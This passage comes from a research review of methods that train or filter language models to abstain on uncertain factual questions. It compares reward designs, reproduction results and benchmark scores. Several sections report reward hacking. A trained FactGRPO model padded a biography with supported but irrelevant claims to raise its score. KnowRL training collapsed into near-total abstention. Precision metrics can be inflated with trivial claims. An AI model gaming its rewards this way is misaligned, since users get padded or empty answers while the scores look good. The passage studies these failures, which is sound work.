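| D: like C, fixed reward | −2.67 | 46.3% | 31.0% | −7.69 | 23.4% | 58.5% |
| Calibrated filter, no selector training | +2.42 | 20.2% | 23.0% | −3.08 | 10.7% | 63.6% |
| Learned selector | +4.25 | 30.9% | 14.5% | −1.20 | 9.5% | 43.0% |
| Always abstain | 0 | 0% | – | 0 | 0% | – |

On TriviaQA, the learned selector showed more answers than the simpler filter and made fewer errors among them. Its advantage was 1.83 points (99% interval 1.04 to 2.59) and appeared with all three seeds. Refitting the simpler filter's scores with the selector's 8,000 labels did not help, so the gain came from learning new features of the questions and answers, not just from having more labels.

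Almost all the rise in average coverage came from the stricter threshold, 0.85. At that threshold, the simpler filter showed only two answers out of 2,000, while the selector answered 20.9% of the questions with a selective risk of 11.3%. At 0.65, both methods answered about 40% of the questions, and the selector reduced selective risk from 23.0% to 16.2%.

The reinforcement learning comparisons used three seeds, too few to tell whether larger groups, varied thresholds or a reward that matched the prompt matter. Each change raised the average score, but the 99% interval for every difference included zero. The largest difference, between C and D, was 3.58 points, with an interval from −2.24 to 8.42. It was positive for two seeds and negative for the third.

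These comparisons were between versions of reinforcement learning, so they do not measure the effect of training itself. All four versions scored far higher than the untrained model with the threshold in its prompt. In an earlier set of experiments by the same researchers, penalizing errors beat a binary correctness reward for all three models on both data sets. The difference for Qwen3 14B on TriviaQA was 16.7 points per 100 questions. However, the models in the new runs did not adapt properly to the threshold. When it rose from 0.65 to 0.85, coverage fell by only 2 points in set-up C, compared with about 20 points for the learned selector.

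On NQ-Open, every method scored lower than always abstaining would have. The selector still ranked answers fairly well, scoring a random correct answer above a random wrong one 78.7% of the time, compared with 64.8% for the original model. But its probabilities were too high. Only 54% of the answers that passed the 0.65 threshold were right, and only 66% of those that passed 0.85. Recalibrating on NQ-Open might correct the probabilities, but Terven and colleagues deliberately kept the calibration from TriviaQA.

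Exact text matching explains some of the poor NQ-Open score. A human reviewer with AI assistance checked 150 responses and judged that 40 of those marked wrong were correct. Correcting these labels raised the selector's NQ-Open score from −1.20 to −0.40, with an interval that included zero. Its advantage on TriviaQA barely changed. The reviewer did not check the remaining responses, so it is unclear whether a full correction would make the NQ-Open score positive.

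### Training a model to state its confidence

A filter can also use a confidence that the model states itself. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained models to give an answer and a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), uses the reward

c − (q − c)²,

where *c* is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. A correct answer with a confidence of 0.9 earns 0.99. A wrong answer with the same confidence earns −0.81, while a wrong answer with a confidence of 0.1 earns only −0.01.

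If the answer has a probability *p* of being correct, the expected reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q².

The expected reward has slope 2(p − q) in *q*, so the model maximizes it by stating a confidence of *p*. The expected reward is then p², which grows with *p*, so the model also does best to give its most probable answer. It gains nothing by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating a confidence of zero.

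Other penalties for poor confidence can fail on this last point. With a logarithmic penalty, an answer with an even chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.5 − log 2, or about −0.19, even if the model accurately states a confidence of 0.5. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero earns 0, which is more.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several passages. They removed some or all of the relevant passages from two thirds of the questions. RLCR and a binary correctness reward gave similar accuracy, 62.1% and 63.0%, but the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy was 0.03 under RLCR and 0.37 under the binary reward. After binary training, stated confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

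They also trained separate classifiers to judge the binary-reward model's answers, an approach similar to the learned selector. On HotpotQA, the better calibrated classifier had a gap of 0.07, almost as small as RLCR's. On six other test sets, its average gap was 0.24 and RLCR's was 0.21. RLCR also separated right answers from wrong ones better there, but neither method's probabilities were accurate enough to use with a fixed threshold, so a developer who showed only answers with a stated confidence above 0.75 could not assume that three quarters of them would be right.

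### Whether to train abstention in or filter afterwards

A model trained with RLCR still answers every question, and the developer adds abstention afterwards by withholding answers whose confidence falls below a threshold. The developer can change this threshold in seconds, so a medical service could use a threshold of 0.95 and a trivia game 0.5 with the same model. Reinforced Hesitation, by contrast, worked best with a separately trained model for each penalty. Filtering also leaves the model's ability to answer unchanged.

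Filtering also avoids the conflict between learning to answer and learning to abstain. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the binary reward gave by far the most correct answers and removed abstention completely. A developer could use that reward to improve the answers and then train a selector to withhold the doubtful ones. Damani and colleagues followed this plan with their classifiers, but they measured calibration rather than how many answers a system should show.

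The case for training a model to abstain is strongest where its confidence is hard to measure from outside. With a short answer, a filter only has to decide whether to withhold it. In a biography, a filter would have to find and score each claim, whereas a trained model can leave out a doubtful date and keep the rest, as Chen and colleagues' model appears to have done. A model trained to abstain also needs no scoring step when it is in use.

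Training a model to abstain may also give better decisions than applying a confidence threshold to its answers. On the competition mathematics problems, Mohamadi and colleagues compared Reinforced Hesitation with a model trained in the style of RLCR, whose answers they withheld when its confidence fell below a threshold. The two did equally well when errors carried no penalty, but Reinforced Hesitation scored higher at every penalty above zero, especially at large ones. This is the most direct evidence for training models to abstain, though it comes from one model on problems with checkable answers.

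An abstention can also save computation if another attempt follows it. Mohamadi and colleagues gave each logic puzzle to their most cautious usable model first, then to a less cautious one whenever a model abstained. This gave 88.1% accuracy with an average of 2.2 attempts per puzzle. Asking a single model again after it abstained raised its accuracy from 77.5% to 92.5%. A filter could trigger the same second attempt, but only after the first model had produced a full answer and the filter had scored it.

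Terven and colleagues' results favour the selector for short factual questions when compute is limited. Their three selector runs took 1.9 hours in total, and the twelve reinforcement learning runs took 23.7 hours. But the selector learned from 2,000 questions and each reinforcement learning run from 504, so the comparison does not show which approach would do better with equal data or much more compute. The selector could also be added to a model already trained to abstain with DPO, KTO or GRPO, but none of these studies tested that.

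## Independent reproduction of the training gains

Most results so far come from researchers testing their own methods with models, questions and scoring rules they chose. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) independently rebuilt five methods in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* They first repeated each method in its original setting, then applied all five to the same model and ran the same tests. They could not fully reproduce the original results of any method, and none gave a substantial gain over the untrained model on the shared tests.

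Two of the five are FLAME, which trains with DPO on responses ranked by factual precision, and FactAlign, Huang and Chen's KTO method. The other three use on-policy reinforcement learning.

### The three reinforcement learning methods

Ren, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *KnowRL*, trained two 7-billion-parameter reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. A correct answer earns 2 points, an abstention 1 and a wrong answer −1. On these points alone, answering scores higher on average than abstaining only when the chance of being correct is above 2/3. The model earns further points for using the right format and for the share of claims in its reasoning that reference texts support.

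After training, one of the models answered 57.7% of 300 SimpleQA questions incorrectly, down from 78.0%, and abstained on 40.7%, up from 20.3%. These rates imply five correct answers both before and after training. Accuracy on attempted questions still rose from 2.1% to 2.8% because the model attempted fewer.

The reward for abstaining caused most of this change. Without the reward for supported reasoning, the model still abstained on 37.3% of questions. When an abstention earned −1, the same as a wrong answer, it abstained on only 20.3%. A DPO baseline, trained to prefer responses from the larger model DeepSeek-R1, cut abstentions to 8.0% and raised wrong answers to 88.0%, though its pairs were not designed to teach abstention.

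FactGRPO is the name that Amatya and colleagues give to the method of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*. It trains a model to write long factual answers. If an answer makes *T* claims and web search results support *F* of them, the reward is

F / (T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μw,

where *w* is 1 if a language model prefers the answer to one from the starting model, and 0 otherwise. The main version uses λ = 0 and μ = 0.1. A bare "I don't know" makes no claims, so it can earn at most 0.1.

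Averaged over six test sets, FactGRPO raised the precision of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct from 45.0% to 68.1% and the number of supported claims per answer from 23.5 to 29.0. DPO reached almost the same precision, 67.8%, but a judge preferred its answers to the original model's only 37.8% of the time, compared with 54.4% for FactGRPO.

*FAITH* (Dong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) samples six answers to each question and sorts the questions by whether any answer is correct and whether the answers agree in meaning. It writes the resulting category, called the "knowledge state", into the prompt and trains the model with SFT and then PPO. A separate model then corrects the answers using passages from Wikipedia.

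FAITH's reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, plus a value between −2 and 2 that depends on the knowledge state and is the same for every response to a given question. A correct answer therefore always earns one point more than a wrong one, and an abstention earns the same as a wrong answer. The published reward formula doesn't reward appropriate abstentions, although Amatya and colleagues describe FAITH as doing so and its truthfulness metric does credit them.

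### Each method in its original setting

The table compares the published results with the reproductions. Changes are in percentage points.

| Method and model | Measure | Published | Reproduced |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| FLAME, Llama 2 70B | Precision on biographies, lead over ordinary SFT and DPO | +5.6 | +2.6 |
| FLAME, Llama 2 70B | Win rate against the same ordinary model | 51.2% | 37.7% |
| FactAlign, released Llama 3 8B | F1 on LongFact | +7.3 | +2.68 |
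| FactAlign, retrained Gemma 2B | F1 on LongFact | +24.8 | −2.64 |
| KnowRL, released model | Accuracy on attempted SimpleQA questions | 1.92% to 4.56% | 2.00% to 5.71% |
| FactGRPO, Llama 3.1 8B | Precision on biographies | 25.9% to 47.1% | 35.8% to 36.9% |
| FAITH, Llama 3 8B | Precision gained from PPO | +1.20 | +0.33 |

Amatya and colleagues partly reproduced FLAME's factual advantage, but not its claim to preserve helpfulness. They found a lower win rate, but they had to replace unreleased reward models and a retired judge, so the method may not be the cause. The DPO stage also added nothing to the advantage over ordinary training that SFT had already provided. In the reproduction, precision on biographies was 54.6% after FLAME's SFT stage and 54.2% after DPO. In the published results, it fell from 49.5% to 47.9%.

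The released FactAlign model beat its base by 2.68 points (95% interval 1.28 to 4.15) on 190 prompts. It made 19% fewer unsupported claims and 6% more supported ones, so it was more accurate without saying less. The gain is only about a third of what Huang and Chen published for this model, though the test questions were not identical.

Amatya and colleagues retrained a Gemma model without the general preference data, and it lost 2.64 points (interval 0.90 to 4.49) after three rounds of training. This agrees with the original finding that FactAlign fails without that data. They infer that the gain depends on the data and not on the KTO objective alone. This is plausible, but they report no retrained model that included the data, and the two results come from different base models.

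The other two reproductions were less complete. The FactGRPO run had 400 training steps, about a tenth of the published number, and Amatya and colleagues predicted a small gain before they evaluated it. Supported claims per biography fell from 12.1 to 10.9. The FAITH run omitted the final correction step, so it should be compared with the published version that also lacks that step. The reproduced model never abstained on three of FAITH's four test sets and almost never on the fourth, which is consistent with a reward that gives no credit for abstaining.

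Amatya and colleagues wrote to all five teams about differences between the papers and the released materials. By the time they wrote up the study, only the FAITH team had replied. It supplied the missing data for the correction step and confirmed that it had lost the settings for Llama 3.

### KnowRL and the collapse into abstention

The gain from the released KnowRL model reproduced, but it shows that accuracy on attempted questions can be very misleading, because this accuracy rose while the number of correct answers fell. On 500 SimpleQA questions, the original model abstained on 10.2% and got 9 of the 449 it attempted right (2.00%). The KnowRL model abstained on 93.0% and got 2 of the 35 it attempted right (5.71%).

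(The figures of 1.92% and 4.56% that Amatya and colleagues quote differ from the 2.1% and 2.8% above, presumably because they come from another version of the KnowRL paper.)

When Amatya and colleagues trained KnowRL themselves, the outcome depended on the learning rate and on whether a round of SFT, called a cold start, came before the reinforcement learning. The learning rate is ten times higher in the released code than in the paper. The table shows the share of abstentions during training.

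| Training run | First fifth | Middle fifth | Last fifth |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Cold start, paper's settings | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| No cold start, paper's settings | 7.2% | 33.7% | 96.8% |
| Cold start, released settings | 0.9% | 85.2% | 98.4% |
| No cold start, released settings | 65.2% | 99.9% | 100.0% |

The reward explains the collapse, because abstaining has a higher expected reward than answering when the model's chance of being right is below 2/3. For a small model, that is true of nearly all hard factual questions. Amatya and colleagues also found a formatting error that hid part of the reasoning from the fact checker, but fixing it did not prevent the collapse.

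The stable run did not learn when to abstain either. The cold start had reduced abstentions from 22.7% to 3.7% on a set of 300 questions. It probably kept training stable by making abstentions too rare for the reward to reinforce.

### All five methods on one model

For the common benchmark, Amatya and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with each method. They used low-rank adapters, which add a small set of trainable parameters and leave the original ones unchanged. GPT-4o graded short answers to 1,000 SimpleQA questions and all 817 TruthfulQA questions.

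| Training | SimpleQA: correct | Abstained | Correct among attempted | TruthfulQA: correct | Abstained | Correct among attempted |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 3.4% | 81.2% | 18.1% | 41.6% | 10.8% | 46.6% |
| FLAME (DPO) | 3.2% | 85.1% | 21.5% | 42.4% | 10.8% | 47.5% |
| FactAlign (KTO) | 3.2% | 81.3% | 17.1% | 43.5% | 11.1% | 48.9% |
| KnowRL | 3.2% | 82.2% | 18.0% | 40.3% | 12.4% | 45.9% |
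| FactGRPO | 5.2% | 41.4% | 8.9% | 23.1% | 36.8% | 36.6% |
| FAITH | 4.9% | 0.0% | 4.9% | 17.0% | 2.9% | 17.5% |

FLAME has the highest accuracy on attempted SimpleQA questions, but it gave two fewer correct answers than the untrained model. It attempted 149 questions, while the untrained model attempted 188. Withholding 39 of the untrained model's attempts at random would have lost about seven correct answers. The difference of about five answers is too small to show that FLAME had learned to select questions well.

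FLAME's wrong answers did fall from 154 to 117, which is useful if errors are costly.

The F score, which combines accuracy on all questions with accuracy on attempted ones, can reward guessing. FactGRPO has the best F score on SimpleQA, at 0.066 against the untrained model's 0.057, but it gave 380 more wrong answers than the untrained model and 18 more correct ones. If each wrong answer carries a penalty L, the untrained model therefore scores higher whenever L is above about 0.05.

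On TruthfulQA, FactGRPO lost about 18 points of accuracy and FAITH lost about 25. The other three methods stayed within two points of the untrained model, and none of those differences was significant.

Testing the models before their final training stage shows which training stage changed abstention. FactAlign has no SFT stage of its own, so it starts from the untrained model.

| Method | Final stage | SimpleQA: abstained before | After | TruthfulQA: abstained before | After |
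|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| FLAME | DPO | 86.0% | 85.1% | 10.0% | 10.8% |
| FactAlign | KTO | 81.2% | 81.3% | 10.8% | 11.1% |
| KnowRL | GRPO | 83.1% | 82.2% | 13.1% | 12.4% |
| FactGRPO | A variant of GRPO | 41.6% | 41.4% | 36.5% | 36.8% |
| FAITH | PPO | 0.1% | 0.0% | 2.9% | 2.9% |

SFT had already produced almost all of the differences between the models. FLAME's higher abstention rate on SimpleQA came from its SFT data, and DPO lowered the rate slightly. Amatya and colleagues suggest that SFT fixes the format and length of the answers, so later training can change the scores only a little. The small training budgets could also explain why the final stages had so little effect.

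Results were similar for long answers. Amatya and colleagues asked for 490 biographies and scored them with VeriScore, which extracts checkable claims and compares them with web search results. Precision was 35.1% without training, 33.8% with FLAME and 34.3% with FactAlign. FAITH had the highest precision, 37.4%, but its answers contained only 0.4 supported claims on average.

### What the rewards favoured

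FAITH's mean biography length fell from 274 words to 3 before PPO began. Its SFT targets are short reference answers, such as a name or a date. Its correctness check also accepts part of a reference answer, so "Wout" would pass for "Wout Weghorst". Amatya and colleagues consider the SFT data the more direct cause of the short biographies, since lenient matching alone does not necessarily favour short answers.

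KnowRL's rewards rely on a short reference answer and a fixed format. On open prompts, the model never used the format and the fact checker could not find matching reference pages, so only the correctness score varied between responses. KnowRL's biographies contained more claims than the untrained model's (29.8 compared with 27.6), but their precision was lower (28.1% compared with 35.1%).

A flaw that matters more for abstention is that the factual part of FactGRPO's reward can favor adding supported but irrelevant claims over only admitting ignorance. When asked for a biography of Diego Suarez, a garden designer, one trained model replied that it might have no information about him, then explained what garden designers do and named some famous ones. The factual part of the reward was 0.93, the value for 13 supported claims and no unsupported ones. It would have been zero if the model had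 stopped after admitting that it didn't know.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues had seen this behaviour in early experiments and added the relevance term to prevent it. In their tests, training for precision alone lowered the model's win rate to 43.5%, and adding the relevance term raised it to 54.4%. In the shorter runs by Amatya and colleagues, including the term made no measurable difference. The term can add at most 0.1 to the reward, so a model can still get far more reward by making true but irrelevant claims.

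The evidence that the scoring rewards padding is clearer than the evidence that training increased it. Supported but irrelevant claims appeared in 36% of FactGRPO's biographies, the low end of a range of about 36% to 46% among the methods that answered at length. On Alpaca-Fact, a set of more varied factual requests, however, removing irrelevant claims lowered FactGRPO's precision by 15 points, the largest drop of any method.

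Amatya and colleagues also scored every model's answers with every method's reward. FLAME's reward gave the untrained model's answers higher scores than FLAME's own. FactGRPO's reward gave FactGRPO's answers the highest scores only because all the other models' answers failed its format check.

### How far the factuality scores can be trusted

Researchers already knew before this study that precision scores are easy to inflate. *CORE* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) showed that models trained to produce obvious or repeated claims can score above 80% while conveying almost no information. The paper's remedy is to count only informative claims that do not repeat one another.

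In the common benchmark, removing irrelevant claims lowered the precision of the models that gave long answers by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 points on Alpaca-Fact. These drops are larger than most differences between the methods.

The choice of evidence mattered even more. When Amatya and colleagues checked the biographies against each person's Wikipedia article instead of the web, precision fell by about 20 points. The article supported only two fifths of the claims that web pages supported. FLAME and FactGRPO moved from below the untrained model to above it, so changing the evidence could reverse the conclusion about whether they helped. FactAlign's original labels and scores both came from Wikipedia.

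Scores for short answers depended on which model judged them. Replacing GPT-4o with gpt-oss-120b changed up to a third of the TruthfulQA grades and raised the untrained model's accuracy from 41.6% to 46.6%. The large losses for FactGRPO and FAITH appeared with both judges.

Two runs of VeriScore on the same responses extracted identical lists of claims from fewer than half of them. The F1 score for long answers also depends on how many supported claims count as full recall, which Amatya and colleagues set to the median across a group of models. Recalculating the median with one more model made FactGRPO's small F1 gain on biographies no longer significant.

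Two members of the team independently labelled 300 claims without seeing the automatic labels. They agreed on whether the web evidence supported the claim in 78% of cases. Of the claims they agreed on, VeriScore matched their verdict on 84%. It was right about 97% of those it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected, so it probably underestimates precision.

The relevance filter erred in a similar direction. The annotators agreed with 99% of its decisions to keep a claim but only 55% of its decisions to remove one, so the drops after filtering are upper bounds. The audit covered claims in long answers and did not check whether GPT-4o had correctly recognized abstentions in short answers.

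### What the comparison says about DPO and KTO

The 3.8-point gap between FLAME's and FactAlign's abstention rates on SimpleQA cannot be attributed to DPO, because the two differed in much more than their losses. FLAME's SFT targets came from people and Llama 2 70B, and its preference data ranked whole responses. FactAlign had no separate SFT stage, and its labels covered both whole responses and single sentences.

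Neither method was designed to teach abstention, and FactAlign's rule labels it undesirable. That rule did not make the model abstain less on short questions, perhaps because FactAlign's training prompts ask for long answers. Training for factuality with either loss did not change abstention much. The results don't establish which loss would work better on data that labels or ranks "I don't know".

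The study's small scale also limits its conclusions. Amatya and colleagues trained each method once on a single 8-billion-parameter model, using adapters and smaller budgets than the original papers. Repeated runs could differ by more than the one or two points that separate most of the methods, and full training of a larger model might produce gains that did not appear here.

The five did not include methods that directly teach abstention, such as those of Cheng and colleagues, Sun and colleagues, and Gao and colleagues. Ren and colleagues provided a small outside test of TruthRL by using it as a baseline on the same 300 SimpleQA questions. It reduced wrong answers from 78.0% to 61.0% and raised abstentions from 20.3% to 37.7%, while correct answers fell from five to four. TruthRL's ternary reward therefore made another model more cautious, but there were too few correct answers to tell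 whether the model abstained on the right questions.

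## What tests of released models show about abstention

Released models have been through several training stages that outside testers did not control, so testing them isolates the effect of one loss less well than a training experiment does. However, these tests cover larger models and many more kinds of questions.

### AbstentionBench

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, assembled 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions that call for abstention, and grouped them into six kinds:

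| Kind | Why a model should not give a definite answer |
|---|---|
| Answer unknown | Nobody knows the answer, as with an unsolved problem |
| False premise | The question assumes something untrue, such as leopards having wings |
| Stale | The answer may have changed since the model's training data ended |
| Subjective | The answer depends on personal viewpoint |
| Underspecified context | The background lacks a necessary fact, as in a medical question without the patient's details |
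| Underspecified intent | The question could mean several things, for instance because it names no country |

Like the unanswerable questions in the R-Tuning tests, most of these questions have no answer anyone could give, so they reveal little about whether a model knows which facts it has learned. The definition of abstention is also broad and includes asking for clarification and correcting the premise, such as by pointing out that leopards have no wings.

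The main measure is recall, the share of questions calling for abstention on which the model abstained. To detect over-abstention, Kirichenko and colleagues also measured precision, the share of abstentions that were appropriate. Precision was close to 100% for most models on most datasets. Their judge, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, matched human annotators on 88% of a sample, but its prompt included the correct label, which may have biased its judgments.

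The 20 models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are out of date. Qwen 2.5 32B had the highest average recall, 71%. Size made little difference, as Llama 3.1 Instruct reached 66% with 8 billion parameters, 64% with 70 billion and 68% with 405 billion.

### One model family after SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning

The comparison most relevant to preference training uses Tülu 3, a family of models built on Llama 3.1. Its developers released a version after each training stage, so Kirichenko and colleagues could test them all. The accuracy figures in the table cover only the answerable questions.

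| Stage | 8B: accuracy | 8B: abstention recall | 70B: accuracy | 70B: abstention recall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.1 base model | 42% | 44% | 50% | 49% |
| After SFT | 65% | 43% | 70% | 57% |
| After DPO | 74% | 53% | 79% | 67% |
| After reinforcement learning | 75% | 51% | 79% | 66% |

DPO raised recall by 10 points at both sizes and accuracy by 9, so the models abstained more without giving fewer correct answers. By contrast, Song and colleagues found that DPO undid most of the abstention that SFT had taught on image questions.

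Some of Tülu's gain may come from practice on similar questions, because its training data included the training split of CoCoNot, one of the benchmark's sources. The gain could also come from the additional data rather than the DPO loss, since no version received further SFT in place of DPO. The gain was also uneven, as the 8B model's recall on questions with missing context dropped sharply during SFT and did not return to the base model's level in later stages.

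Llama 3.1 Instruct shows how much depends on the data. It was trained from the same base models as Tülu, also with SFT and DPO, in repeated rounds. The 8B Llama model has a recall of 66%, 13 points above Tülu's after DPO, while the 70B Llama model is 3 points below Tülu's.

Tülu's last training stage rewarded answers that a program could check, mainly in mathematics. Recall fell by 2 points in the smaller model and 1 in the larger. These drops fit the argument by Kalai and colleagues that scoring only correctness encourages guessing, but they support it only weakly because they are small and come from one run per model size.

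### Reasoning models abstain less

Training models to reason at length had a much larger effect. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary assistants from which other developers had made them:

| Model | Accuracy | Abstention recall |
|---|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 78% | 66% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B | 81% | 46% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct | 75% | 71% |
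| s1.1 32B | 80% | 43% |

Recall fell by 20 and 28 points, which the paper's abstract reports as an average drop of "24%". Recall fell even in mathematics and science, where the models often invented the missing facts and solved the resulting problem.

Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that rewarding correctness biases models towards definite answers. The link is indirect here, because neither reasoning model went through reinforcement learning. Both learned through SFT to imitate a larger model's reasoning.

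When s1.1 was allowed to reason for up to 4,096 tokens instead of 512, its accuracy rose, but its abstention recall stayed flat on one set of mathematics problems and fell on another. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed.

The reasoning often expressed doubts that the final answer left out. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models can partly recognize internally whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain. In AbstentionBench, a system prompt describing when to abstain raised recall with little loss of precision, so the failure is partly that models don't act on their doubts.

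### Choosing "Unknown" on questions that have an answer

Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) looked for needless abstentions rather than missed ones in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*. In the current version of their study, they tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite on 1,000 logic problems, each with premises and a conclusion that is either true or false. They first offered only those two options, then added "Unknown". The shares of wrong answers below were calculated by subtraction.

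| Options | Correct | Wrong | "Unknown" |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| True or False | 79.4% | 20.6% | – |
| True, False or Unknown | 59.5% | 6.0% | 34.5% |

When Ling and colleagues removed the option to abstain, the models correctly answered about 66% of the problems they had previously declined, compared with 50% for guessing. A model that could solve a third of these problems and guessed on the rest would do equally well, so the researchers' conclusion that the models can solve them but decline anyway is too strong.

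The abstentions were also somewhat selective. They removed about 15 wrong answers and 20 correct ones per 100 problems, so adding the option to abstain improves the score if the penalty L for a wrong answer is above about 1.4.

When the third option was "Triangular" or "Cerulean", the models chose it almost as often as "Unknown", with a difference of at most 6.2 points. This is the better evidence for an artifact, because the models seem to choose any third option when uncertain. However, adding "Unknown" to multiple-choice questions that already had four options never lowered accuracy by more than 4.2 points.

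Another possible explanation for the abstentions on the logic problems is that the models made mistakes in logic rather than admitting ignorance. Both source datasets use "Unknown" as the correct label when the premises do not settle the conclusion, so a model can choose it by reasoning incorrectly. This would explain why the models attributed at least 94.6% of these abstentions to the problem rather than to their own ability.

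Ling and colleagues looked for the source of the habit by comparing three versions of Olmo 3 7B: the base model, one trained with SFT, and one trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base. They tracked the probability of "Unknown" through the layers of each model. Adding "Unknown" as an option raised this probability most in the SFT version and least in the reinforcement learning version. The rise was concentrated in the later layers. They identify SFT as the main source, but they did not examine a DPO version, so their results do not show whether preference training strengthens or weakens the habit.

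In the smaller Gemma 4 models, instruction tuning raised both accuracy and the share of "Unknown" answers. In the two largest, it still raised accuracy but changed the share of "Unknown" answers much less. Ling and colleagues suggest that SFT examples confuse the model because the target is the same whether a problem has no answer or is too hard.

### How both findings can hold

AbstentionBench finds too little abstention and Ling and colleagues find too much, but they test different situations. Most AbstentionBench prompts do not mention abstention, and the questions used to measure recall have no definite answer. Ling and colleagues use logic problems that do have answers, and their prompt lists "Unknown" as a choice.

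A model that responds more to the form of the prompt than to its own chance of being right would try to solve a mathematics problem with missing numbers because it looks like an ordinary problem, and would choose "Unknown" on a solvable one because the option is there. SFT could teach both habits, since it trains a model to match certain kinds of prompts with certain kinds of replies. Tülu's recall on questions with missing context also dropped sharply during SFT.

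This is an inference, because no model appears in both studies. Some cues also work better than others. The frontier models that Mohamadi and colleagues tested almost never abstained when the prompt stated a large penalty for errors.

### Correct, wrong and withheld answers in current models

The best public figures for models in use in late 2026 come from *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a factual recall test with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Artificial Analysis (2025), the company that runs the test, gives 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention. The net score per 100 questions is the number of correct answers minus the number of wrong ones. The best model in November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8, and only two others scored above zero.

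Scores have since risen a great deal. The first two rows below are from early November 2026 and use Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from which the company had removed questions that had become too easy. The other rows use the original questions and come from the company's results for September, August, April and March 2026.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Unanswered or partial | Net score |
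|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 4 Carbon, November (v1.1) | 59% | 5% | 37% | 54 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, November (v1.1) | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, September | 67% | 24% | 9% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5, August | 65% | 22% | 13% | 43 |
| GPT-5.5, April | 57% | 37% | 6% | 20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, March | 55% | 22% | 23% | 33 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, March | 56% | 40% | 4% | 16 |

For most rows, the wrong share is the accuracy minus the net score. For Gemini 4 Carbon, the calculation uses the published "hallucination rate" of 11%, which is the share of wrong answers among all replies that are not correct. If *c* is the percentage correct, then

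c − 54 = 0.11 × (100 − c),

which gives a *c* of about 58.6. Rounding explains why that row adds up to 101%.

Fable 5.1 gave the most correct answers of any model, but Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score because it withheld far more answers. About 7% of the answers it gave were wrong, compared with 24% for Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 would score higher than Gemini 4 Carbon only if the penalty L were below about 0.5.

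The hallucination rate can mislead when read alone. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate in November, 4%, but its net score is outside the top three. These figures imply that it answered at most about 48% of the questions correctly and left about half or more unanswered.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led in September with a net score of 44. Its accuracy was outside the top three and therefore at most 65%, so its wrong answers were at most about 21%.

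Laboratories also report on abstention in system cards, the documents they publish about a new model's abilities and risks. Anthropic reports in its card for Claude Mythos 5.1 that the model abstains less often than Mythos 5 when answering factual questions without search. It gives more correct answers and more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower. The independent results for Fable, which shares an underlying model with Mythos, are similar. From Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, correct and wrong answers each rose by about 2 per 100 questions, so the newer model answers more often but is no better at choosing which questions to answer.

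More reasoning does not affect these models consistently. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, a review of that model's system card, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that higher effort settings often turned "I don't know" into a wrong answer. But in Artificial Analysis' August results, Claude Opus 5 got 61% right and 24% wrong at its highest setting, and 60% right and 25% wrong at the next one down.

Anthropic has since replaced the Claude models in the table, with *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) dated 9 November.

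### Why the scores cannot be traced to a training objective

Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro had nearly the same accuracy, but the newer model gave 18 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions. This change could come from preference pairs that rank "I don't know" above a wrong answer, binary labels that mark abstention as desirable, a ternary reward, different SFT targets, or a filter that withholds doubtful answers. The scores would show the same pattern in each case.

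Developers seldom publish enough to decide between such explanations. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, lists the training data and methods of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 as undisclosed. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz found no meaningful difference between the training summary for the 5.2 models and earlier summaries. Successive models may also differ in size and pretraining data, which affect how many facts they know and therefore how often they should abstain.

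Tülu is more open, but AbstentionBench doesn't include a version of it trained with KTO, so the benchmark's results don't show whether good-or-bad labels would have produced the same 10-point gain.
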